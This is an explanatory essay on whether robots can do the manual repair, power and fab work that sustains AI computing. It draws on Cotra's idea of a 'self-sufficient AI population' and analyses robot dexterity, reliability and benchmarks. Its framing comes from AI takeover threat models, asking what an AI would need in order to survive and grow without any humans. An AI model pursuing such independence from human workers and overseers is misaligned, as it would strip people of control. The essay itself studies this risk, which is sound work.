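# Can robots do the manual work that keeps AI computing infrastructure running?

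## What it means for AI to run without human workers

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair, much of it by hand. Technicians replace failed parts in data centers, mechanics keep power plants running, miners extract raw materials, and engineers maintain the machines in chip factories (fabs). The question of whether robots could do this work instead comes up in debates about AI risk because an AI that lost its human workers might soon lose its computers too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, listed the ability to operate without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

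### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined the term "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It means a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, which means they can't depend on any human labor, physical or mental.

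The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run and repair power plants through robots, but people still did those jobs. If the people vanished, the AI would have the skill but too few robots, and it might struggle to build more before the grid failed. Cotra likes this feature of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she wants anyone who doubts that to have a specific claim to dispute.

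The required level of output, however, is low. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector with nobody operating them. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and combines multiply what a farmer can do but would sit idle without farmers, and output would fall to zero. The next stages she describes are parity, where losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy, where output would rise if the people left. An AI population that was only just self-sufficient could survive with output far below today's.

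The idea also has weaker versions, in which AIs need some people. Cotra debated it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), published by the magazine Asterisk. She suggested counting how many people a population of AIs still needs, and asking whether they must be specialists or could be anyone willing to follow an AI's instructions. She guessed that AIs currently need tens of millions of people, and said she wished somebody would map the whole production chain to find out.

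### Lasting a while, lasting indefinitely, and growing

"Keeping the computers running" can mean three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest form of running AI without human workers is keeping the installed machines going for a limited time. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft Research, report that a physical repair usually takes days, and that cloud companies install spare links, servers and storage to keep their services running in the meantime. AI clusters have less spare hardware, because a spare for every network link, or a spare memory module for every GPU (the processor that does most AI computing), would be too expensive and use too much energy. A single failure can therefore take a sizable part of a cluster offline. Without repairs, capacity would shrink from the first week.

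An AI data center can run indefinitely only with a steady supply of new parts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a data center in orbit, serviced by robots, would need about 70 interventions per megawatt each year to replace parts that have failed or reached the end of their lives. Random failures alone would use up 1.3 to 2.0 tonnes of replacement parts per megawatt each year. Scaled in proportion to a 100-megawatt site, that is about 7,000 interventions and 130 to 200 tonnes a year. These are design estimates for hardware that faces radiation and other hazards of space, so they shouldn't be applied to data centers on the ground. Data centers on the ground would still need a continuing supply of parts, and a stockpile of spares would only extend the time they could run without one.

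A robot-run fab may work and still not make enough chips to sustain the AI population that relies on it. If a fraction *f* of *N* chips wears out each year, the fabs must make at least *f* × *N* new ones to keep the number steady. With a million chips and an illustrative failure rate of 5%, the fabs would have to make 50,000 chips a year. A robot-run fab that made 10,000 a year would be a historic achievement, but the AI population would still shrink, though more slowly than with no new chips.

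Cotra expects that AIs could at first make more copies of themselves on the same hardware, by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient. To keep growing in number once those gains ran out, they would need more quartz, wafers, chips, buildings and power stations on top of those needed for replacement, and eventually new sources of whatever ran short.

Her definition requires growth, so an AI that only kept its numbers steady would not meet it. Vermeer's requirement is looser. His hypothetical AI has to keep running after society collapses only until it finishes its task, which might take years.

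### From a failed link back to the mine

Repairing a single network fault can take several manual steps. When a link between two racks at Microsoft starts dropping data, Hong and colleagues report, a technician first reseats the optical transceiver, the small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light for a fiber cable. The technician pulls the module out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the module and the end of the cable. An 800-gigabit link can have eight fibers in one cable, and each needs its own inspection. Next the technician replaces the module, then the cable, which usually means laying new fiber in the trunks beside and above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch.

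Replacing the module uses up a spare. When the spares run out, somebody has to make another module, which requires chips from a fab. The fab needs a great deal of electricity and ultra-pure silicon, which other plants refine from mined minerals. The power plant has pumps, valves and control electronics that also wear out, and replacing the electronics requires more chips, so the supply chain is circular.

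Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) traces the supply chain from quartz, gallium and rare earths through silicon ingots and fabs to a few thousand large data center sites. A related Globaia map covers 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A robot workforce would have to do the work at all of these places, or find substitutes for what they make, and operate the ships and trucks between them.

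People disagree about where the chain stops. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, which includes thousands of minor components that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn many of these jobs at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training on a broad mix of text. Her answer depends on physical skills spreading from task to task in the same way.

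### Operating a plant and maintaining it

Operators already do much of the work of running industrial equipment from screens. According to the Manila Bulletin, engineers in one Philippine control room operate 21 hydropower plants on two islands and a solar farm in a third region. Power Magazine describes similar centers at Siemens Energy, where staff monitor gas turbines, steam plants and wind farms remotely, reducing the number of people on site. *Remote Operations* (2020), a brochure from the vendor GE Digital, cites a US power company that manages "zero-staff" peaking units on a storm-prone coast. These generators run only when demand is high.

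An AI could take over that kind of job without a robot, since the inputs are sensor readings and the outputs are commands. It couldn't take over maintenance the same way. Another of GE Digital's customers starts up a distant gas plant remotely and uses software to narrow down any fault, but then has to send an operator to the plant.

An outage at a Microsoft data center shows what can happen when too few workers are on site. Data Center Dynamics reported that a dip in the utility's voltage tripped the cooling units and the temperature began to climb. There weren't enough staff to restart the units, and the automatic system could only shut down the servers. Microsoft could have designed the system to restart the units itself, and said afterward that it was looking for ways to make its automation more resilient to such dips. Better design can therefore remove some of what looks like manual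 work, but not repairs such as replacing a burnt-out compressor.

Finding faults has long been easier to automate than fixing them. According to the survey in *Maintenance automation* (2025), which seems to describe the robotics of several years earlier, methods for diagnosing faults were well established, but people still made most of the corrections. Robots in process plants were mainly used for inspection, and the few that did repairs followed motions programmed by hand.

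So far automation seems to have raised the demand for repair workers. O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, which draws on US Labor Department projections, shows the number of industrial machinery mechanics in the United States growing 17%, from 429,500 in 2023 to 503,300 in 2033. The department, as quoted by the careers site Vault, explains that more automated machinery needs more people to keep it in working order. Ten-year projections like this mostly extend past patterns, so they are weak evidence about what robots will be able to do by 2033, but better evidence that human labor moves from production to upkeep when a factory automates. Lee, who said he did not know the industry well, suspects that fabs already look like this, with most routine tasks automated and people on the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing.

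### Kinds of robot

The standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. In a draft dated December 2025, ISO (2025) classes a teleoperated manipulator, an arm that a person controls from a distance, as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The distinction matters for self-sufficiency because a person operating the arm remotely is still a human worker.

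Factories rely on fixed industrial arms, which are bolted to the floor and repeat programmed motions on parts that arrive in a known position. Lee says these arms are cheap and durable and can often do 90% of a task, provided a human sets the box of parts down next to them. A mobile manipulator, which has one or more arms on a moving base, can go to where the work is, but it has to adapt to a slightly different scene every time it stops.

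Inspection robots look and measure but do not repair. Data center companies are very interested in Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that patrols sites and streams video (Fortune, 2026). Meta is testing its wheeled inventory-tracking robot on failure inspections. According to the technology site tbreak, the robot's camera cannot tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people still do some checks.

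Meta uses a self-driving tugger to haul heavy server racks. Factories have long carried parts on simpler vehicles that follow markers along a set path.

Humanoid robots have two arms and a roughly human shape, and move on legs or wheels. Mines, plants and server halls already suit human bodies, so in principle one humanoid design could work in all of them. Hyperscale Data, a company with a data center campus in Michigan, plans a fleet of 143, starting with 30, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*. This purchase plan is not yet evidence of what the robots can do there. Hong and colleagues think the human shape is a poor fit for most data center tasks and prefer many small, specialized robots.

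### Dexterity, reliability and autonomy

Comparing any of these machines with a worker requires at least three measurements, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Dexterity is the ability to grasp, move and fit objects with the precision, force control and touch that a task needs. Lee observes that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the grip has to apply just the right force.

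Reliability is about breakdowns. Engineers track the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR), and combine them into availability, the share of time a machine is fit to work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor fails and it has to go back to the factory. If the repair takes two days, the robot is available a seemingly tolerable 78% of the time (7 days in 9), but it breaks down about 40 times a year. A fleet of a thousand would need about 40,000 repairs a year, which people or other robots would have to make.

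ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The practical way to measure it is to count interventions, the times a person has to help, correct, restart or rescue the robot. A robot may plug in connectors all day without a mechanical fault and still need somebody to free it from a tangle of cables once per shift. A teleoperated arm can be very dexterous and have no autonomy.

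### Automation levels 0 to 4

Hong and colleagues adapted the well-known scale for self-driving cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, to data center repair.

| Level | Name | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Skilled technicians do everything by hand |
| 1 | Operator assistance | Technicians operate automated devices that help them |
| 2 | Partial automation | Robots do specialized tasks under supervision, or people teleoperate them |
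| 3 | High automation | Robots do entire tasks from start to finish with limited supervision |
| 4 | Full automation | Robots do every repair in the data center, unsupervised |

The levels also apply to power plants, mines and fabs if "repair" includes manual production work. They work best for one task at a time, since the same building may have a Level 3 rack tugger and plumbing work at Level 0. The level can also depend on how people use a machine. Microsoft's prototype for cleaning fiber ends is Level 1 when a technician plugs the cable into it, and part of a Level 2 or 3 system when a robot arm does. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes Meta's trials of robots that swap cables and restart servers. These trials are around Level 2 because people still supervise the delicate work.

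The steps between levels are probably not equally difficult. In 2024 Hong and colleagues were working between Levels 2 and 3, and believed that the rest would be easier once they had reached Level 2. Experience with self-driving cars suggests otherwise. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's robotaxi software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but the time needed to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. Server halls are more orderly than streets, and their owners can redesign them, which supports the Microsoft researchers' view. But Level 4 requires robots to handle every repair, including the rare and awkward ones.

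Even a Level 4 data center would be far from self-sufficient. Its robots could install any spare part, but people might still make the parts and repair the robots. Hong and colleagues recognize the second problem and do not want today's data center technicians to become robot technicians.

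## What robot hands can and cannot do

### Plugging in a connector

A technician pushes a new optical transceiver into its slot in a few seconds and hardly thinks about it. A robot makes the same movement in seven steps, which rely on different sensors and control methods.

| Step | What has to happen | Main sensors | Usual control method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | Find the module and the slot in three dimensions | Cameras, often with depth | Software that estimates each object's position and angle |
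| Grasp | Hold the module firmly without twisting or crushing it | Palm camera, fingertip pressure, motor current | Close to a set position, then hold a set force |
| Align | Bring the module to the mouth of the slot at the right angle | Cameras, joint-angle sensors | Move, compare the new image with the goal, move again |
| Feel contact | Detect that an edge has touched, and on which side | Force sensor in the wrist, fingertip touch | Approach slowly and stop when the force passes a threshold |
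| Correct | Slide and tilt the module until it enters the slot | Wrist force and fingertip touch | Soft, springy control with a small search pattern, or a learned policy |
| Seat | Push until the latch engages | Force and position | Push up to a force limit |
| Confirm | Check that the latch holds and the link works | A sudden drop in force, a light tug, the link light | Compare the readings with a good insertion and retry if they differ |

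A robot can rely mostly on cameras to guide a module to the opening of its slot. A good camera system might position the module to within a millimeter or two, but a tight slot leaves only a few tenths of a millimeter of play. The hand has to correct the remaining error after its fingers and the module have blocked the camera's view. From then on, the forces on the fingers and wrist provide more information than the image.

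A stiff arm can do damage at this point. An arm under position control behaves roughly like a spring that pulls toward its target:

F = K × Δx

K is the stiffness, and Δx is the distance between the part's actual position and the controller's target. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter, an error of 1 millimeter presses the module sideways with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. Engineers therefore make the arm act like a much softer spring during contact, a method called impedance control. At 500 newtons per meter, the same error produces half a newton, and the module can slide along the edge until it drops in.

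The controller also has to react quickly. If the stiff arm keeps moving at 5 centimeters per second after contact, the force grows by 1 newton every millisecond. This is one reason to split control into layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three such layers in the company's humanoids. The slowest interprets the scene and plans, the next turns sensor readings into joint positions 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

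Starting a bolt also requires rotation. A mechanic often turns the bolt backward first, until the end of its thread drops past the start of the hole's thread with a faint click, and then turns it forward. The first forward turns should need almost no torque. If the torque climbs early, the threads have probably crossed, and more force will ruin them.

Unlike a factory arm, a repair robot usually has no fixture to hold each part in place, so it must rely more on its senses. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden that suggests how much hands depend on touch. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, fumbling repeatedly at the box and failing to pick up a match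 that had fallen on the table. She could still see, and she could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

### Human hands and robot hands

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, according to research that Brooks cites. Some respond to gentle indentation, others to stretching of the skin, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect muscle length and tension.

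Robot hands have begun to acquire some of these senses. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure 03, a humanoid that Figure unveiled in 2025, has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. That is slightly more than a US penny weighs, so the fingertips should detect a module touching the edge of a slot. But to correct a bad insertion, the hand also has to detect where the edge is pressing on the finger and whether the part is slipping, which takes many sensing points.

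The fingers and thumb of a human hand have a little over 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors, lists 16 for the hands of the Figure 03 robot. Even if that is the count for each hand, it is somewhat below the human number. The shortfall matters most for movements inside the hand, such as rolling a screw between the fingers until it points the right way, and much less for holding a module and pushing.

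Strength is harder to compare. Figure 03 can carry up to 20 kilograms, but that limit reflects the strength of its arms and back more than its fingers. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers that were strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Many other robots pick things up with suction cups.

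These simple grippers are durable, and an engineer can shape one to fit a particular part. But if a plant needs a different gripper for every kind of part, a general-purpose robot loses much of its appeal.

Robot hands are also slow at many tasks. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Figure robot folded four towels almost without a mistake but took more than five minutes. A plant could still use slow robots for maintenance by running several in place of one quick worker, but an AI would then need more robots.

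Robot hands also cannot heal. Timothy B. Lee pointed out in his debate with Cotra that a cut finger repairs itself, and that nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar. He compared the problem to flight, where airplanes outperform birds in some respects but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Lee thought human hands might keep an advantage at some tasks because biology works so differently from steel and plastic, but he wasn't sure. A robot with replaceable fingers may not need to heal if something else can make and fit the replacements.

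### How robots learn to use their hands

Engineers used to work out the geometry of each grasp by hand. Many now train a neural network, called a learned policy, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements.

Training often begins with demonstrations. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes at length, describes the usual procedure. A person controls the robot through a second set of arms or a virtual-reality headset and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The network then learns to imitate the recordings. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize

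average of ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²

where *o* is what the robot sensed at a given moment, *a* is the movement the person made, and π_θ(o) is the movement the network would have made. The weakness of imitation is that small errors add up. A slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

The practical remedy is to collect more data where the robot fails. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's partners do this in rounds. They train a model on a first set of demonstrations, watch where the robot goes wrong, and record more demonstrations of those situations. The paper also announced paid or trial access to this process.

 

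The company's service, in beta testing since October 2026, lets outside developers upload their own recordings and adapt its latest models. One developer, Almond, had its two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers for its own assembly after four days of this work. Another, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. These examples cover a range of tasks but don't include success rates. Most of the robots ran on models in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. A robot that repairs network links would need its model on board, or a connection that doesn't depend on the link it is fixing.

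A vision-language-action model applies the same training to many tasks at once. It usually starts from a network already trained on images and text, so it can recognize objects and follow instructions in words, and then learns to output movements. Google DeepMind's newest, introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety. Developers hope that skills will carry over to new places and objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called this generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

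In reinforcement learning on real robots, the robot attempts the task itself rather than only imitating a person, receives a reward when it succeeds, and adjusts its policy to raise its expected total reward. It can become faster or more accurate than the person who demonstrated the task. Training takes time and wears the robot. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 attempts take 83 hours, and a person or machine has to reset the scene after each one. Connectors suit this method fairly well, because a working link automatically confirms success and the robot can unplug the cable and start again.

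Because robot data is slow to collect, companies have turned to recordings of people. Figure first tried to buy such data but found the quality and variety too low, so it built a phone app to collect its own, according to the company's *Introducing Index*. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to the resulting dataset, Index, each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. That is equivalent to about 2,100 people recording at once.

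Human recordings help only if a network can relate a person's hand to a robot's. Physical Intelligence found that a model with no earlier robot training represented human and robot data quite separately. As the researchers trained it on more robot data, and more varied data, the two representations became more similar and the model generalized better.

The company Generalist gets around part of the mismatch by having people demonstrate tasks with a pair of simple handheld grippers. GeekPark's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 model can watch one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and attempt the task immediately, with no further training. In one test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then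 tipped them into the bowl. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so a short demonstration probably wouldn't teach a new kind of contact, such as the feel of a crossed screw thread.

### What the best systems of 2026 achieved

Videos of robots at work rarely show how often they fail. Figure's earlier Helix 02 model unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 consecutive actions, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts.

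Figure was much more open about Helix 2.5. In September 2026 its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage from 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and the company's write-up, *Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. "Zero-shot" here means that the robots had never been in these homes or trained on the toys, towels or bedding in the test. But they had already learned the three chores elsewhere, with a separately adapted version of the model for each.

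To measure what Index contributed, Figure also tested a policy with the same design and the same task data but no training on Index. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts from Figure's chart:

| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
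| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports the lower total as 9%, but the counts work out to 8%. A robot got no credit for partly completing a chore, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site.

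GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that other roboticists were less impressed. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival Sunday Robotics, said useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and pointed to the 183 failures. His company's ACT-2 system had succeeded on 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in a folding test.

The two results are closer than they look, because Sunday counted single garments while Figure required four towels in a row. If each towel has an independent probability *p* of success, then *p*⁴ = 0.62 gives *p* ≈ 0.89. By the same reasoning, a 40% success rate with about 14 toys means roughly 94% per toy. Sunday's system would finish four garments in a row about 96% of the time, so it is still much more reliable, though its test did not involve walking around 30 unfamiliar homes.

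Nikolai Ensslen, a founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, drew the harsher conclusion that the failures prove imitation learning doesn't generalize. That seems too strong, because human data produced a sevenfold improvement in homes the robots had never entered. This is some generalization, even if it is far from dependable.

Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on four sizes of the Index dataset, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. The results of the three smaller runs predicted that of the largest very closely. But a lower prediction error doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so these results don't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 99%.

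Generalist reported that its GEN-1 model, trained on more than 500,000 hours of data, raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, according to GeekPark. Scores are much lower on RoboDojo, a broader benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The leading model there had an average success score of 36.05 at the start of December 2026, as Huanqiu's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported. That model, from the Chinese company Manifold AI, beat entries from Nvidia and OpenAI. Robots can therefore be very good at tasks their developers have prepared for, while the best general model still fails most of a varied set.

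General-purpose language models are another way to control robots. GeekPark reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 impressed roboticists with its ability to try something on an unfamiliar task, look at the result and correct itself, more than with its speed or steadiness. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test of this ability. Each model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks and practices each task five times. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. This is closer to what a repair robot would face at an unfamiliar site than a test of rehearsed movements is.

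### The NIST task boards

The assembly task boards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) resemble repair work more closely than towels and toys do. The basic board is a plate on which a robot has to insert pegs, mesh gears, thread nuts and plug in several common electrical connectors, then take them out again. Other boards add flexible parts such as belts and cables. Any laboratory can build the same board, so researchers can compare robots on success rate and time.

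The number of trials matters as much as the success rate. If a robot succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Ten successful insertions in a row therefore show only that the rate is at least 74%, and it takes about 300 in a row to show that it is at least 99%.

Figure, Sunday and Generalist chose their own tasks for the results above, so nobody can convert those results into a score on a NIST board. A NIST score would be better evidence than towel folding that a robot can plug in a transceiver. But even the board is easier than a crowded rack, where cables get in the way and the robot has to reach the connector first.

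### Bodies or brains

If robots can't yet do a mechanic's work, the obstacle is either their bodies or the software that controls them. Ajeya Cotra drew this distinction in her debate with Lee and leaned toward software, which she thinks was also the obstacle for self-driving cars. If software is the obstacle, a better model could make existing humanoids useful soon after its release. Improving the hands would take longer, because somebody has to design, test and manufacture new ones.

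Brooks makes the most detailed case that robot hands and their sensors are inadequate. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language after engineers put the data into a form that drew heavily on human perception. Speech systems cut sound into short slices and split them into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks look for the same patterns all over a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models begin with text, which people had already invented to record speech. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it, send it elsewhere and play it back. Training on video, however much is used, leaves out this signal, which human hands depend on.

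Part of this history is open to doubt. Later image models dropped much of the built-in structure, and some speech models learn from the raw sound wave. But all of these models had recordings of light or sound to learn from, and Brooks complains that recordings of touch barely exist.

Robots may not need to sense the world as people do. Collier, the debate's moderator, compared robot touch to vision in self-driving cars, which add lidar and radar because a camera can't do everything a human eye does. A robot handling a transceiver might replace much of the sensation in a fingertip with a palm camera, a force sensor in the wrist and the network's own error reports.

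Helix 2.5 is also a partial answer. Brooks had singled out Figure's plan to teach robots from recordings of people, and a year later such recordings raised Helix 2.5's success rate from 8% to 56%. The hardware was the same in both conditions, so the whole improvement came from better control. That supports Cotra for these chores. It is weak evidence about handling connectors because, as Holson explains, folding cloth needs neither strong wrist forces nor fine touch, and a precision of one to three centimeters is enough.

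Teleoperation is a more direct test, because if a skilled person can do a task through a robot, the robot's body is capable of it. Surgeons have stitched tissue through remotely controlled instruments since about 2000. For most of that time they had little or no force feedback and judged the tension from a magnified image. Their instruments are specialized and expensive, but this work shows that good vision and fine mechanical control can make up for a lot of missing touch. Teleoperated demonstrations recorded to train a network provide similar evidence, because a person must complete the task through the robot before the network can copy it.

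Success through teleoperation shows that a robot's hardware can do a task, but failure doesn't show that it can't. The fault may lie in the link between person and robot, and an AI that reads the robot's sensors directly would not have that problem. Holson notes that people controlling ordinary robot arms can't feel forces at the wrist, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch. He estimates from videos that their precision is around one to three centimeters. A connector with a few tenths of a millimeter of play needs something like 30 to 100 times better precision.

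Better links between a person and a robot hand could show in more cases whether the hand itself is the limit. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 centimeters from the wearer's own. The robot fingers copy the wearer's movements, their touch sensors record contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. If a skilled mechanic still couldn't do a task through such a device, that would be good evidence that the hand is the limit.

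The match experiment also supports both sides of the dispute. The woman with numb fingertips had lost much of her sense of touch, which made her slow and clumsy, but her brain was unaffected and she still lit the match in about half a minute. An AI with similar skill might manage many repairs with mediocre hands if the extra time and dropped parts were acceptable, though a dropped screw inside a running machine can do far more harm than a dropped match.

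Cotra said she would want to know whether good robot hands don't exist yet because engineers don't know how to build them or because nobody has found it profitable. She wondered whether $100 million would buy a great one. Figure's initial commitment to computing power for Helix is $3.5 billion, according to Fox, or 35 times that amount, so at least one humanoid maker is investing heavily in control. Lee conceded that robot hands might not have to match ours. He thought large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

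## How often robots fail or need human help

The cheap robots with poor hands that Lee imagined would still have to finish their jobs and stay in working order. Better software mostly helps robots fail fewer tasks, while breakdowns depend more on motors, wiring, heat and wear.

### How small errors add up

Most repairs have many steps, and a single bad step can spoil the job. If a job has *n* steps and the robot succeeds at each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

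chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 20-step repair about 82% of the time. To complete 99.9% of these repairs, it would have to succeed at about 99.995% of steps, or make one error in 20,000 steps instead of one in 100.

People don't reach high success rates by never slipping. A technician who misses the slot notices and tries again, and a robot can do the same. Suppose it can catch and safely repeat a share *r* of its failed steps, as many times as it needs to. Its chance of eventually getting a step right rises from *p* to

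p / (1 − r(1 − p))

For the same 20-step repair, with 99% success on each attempt, the results are:

| Share of failed steps the robot can catch and safely repeat | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.8% |
| 99.5% | 99.9% |

A robot that recovers from nearly all its mistakes can therefore be as dependable as one that makes 200 times fewer mistakes. Improving recovery is probably the easier way to make a robot dependable, which is why roboticists took such an interest in GPT-6's tendency to check its results and correct itself.

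The formula overestimates how often retries succeed, though, because it treats each attempt as independent. If glare on a metal panel hides the slot from the camera on the first attempt, it will do so again unless the robot moves its head or the lamp. The robot also has to detect that it failed. A transceiver that is almost fully seated may pass a link test and drop out a week later, after the robot has moved on.

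Some errors can't be fixed by trying again. A robot that bends a pin or cracks the end of a fiber needs a new part before it can continue, and one that unplugs the wrong cable takes a working link offline. If one step in 1,000 ends in an error like this, about 2% of 20-step jobs will fail even if the robot recovers from every other mistake. Engineers can lower that figure by limiting the robot's force and making it approach parts slowly, but the work then takes longer.

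### How long a robot runs before it breaks

Makers of industrial arms commonly quote a mean time between failures (MTBF) of tens of thousands of hours for arms that stay in one place and repeat known motions. These are the vendors' own figures, but factories have used such arms for decades and would have noticed if the figures were wildly wrong.

Humanoids have no comparable record. One of the longest published trials took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's robot, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours during the 11-month deployment, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. That running time is equivalent to about 125 full shifts, or about six months of weekdays.

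Assembly Magazine reported that Figure described the hardware failures as "minimal", but the magazine gave no count. Five failures in 1,250 hours would mean a mean time between failures of about 250 hours. Even with no failures, a test of that length would be too short to show much, because it would support only a mean time between failures above roughly 420 hours, with 95% confidence.

The availability formula shows how much the difference in MTBF between a humanoid and an industrial arm could matter. The figures in the table are for a fleet of 1,000 machines that each run 7,000 hours a year, with illustrative MTBFs of 250 hours for a humanoid and 50,000 hours for an industrial arm.

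| MTBF | Time to repair | Availability | Repairs per year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 48 hours | 84% | 28,000 |
| 250 hours | 2 hours | 99% | 28,000 |
| 50,000 hours | 48 hours | 99.9% | 140 |

Quick repairs, such as swapping a whole forearm, would make the humanoids available almost as much of the time as the arms. But people or robots would still have to do 28,000 repairs a year and supply the replacement forearms.

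Whether an AI could tolerate frequent breakdowns depends on how many robots it needs. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid robots could manage even if they broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He thinks it would need something more like tens of millions. If ten million robots each broke down weekly, they would need about 520 million repairs a year.

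Humanoids are also at a disadvantage because they have many more joints than an industrial arm. If a robot has to stop whenever one of its *k* joints fails, and the joints are all equally durable, then its mean time between failures is that of a single joint divided by *k*. With joints that each last 300,000 hours on average, a six-joint arm would average 50,000 hours between failures and a 40-joint humanoid 7,500. This rule is pessimistic because a humanoid might keep working with a stiff finger, but it also leaves out failures of batteries, cameras and computers.

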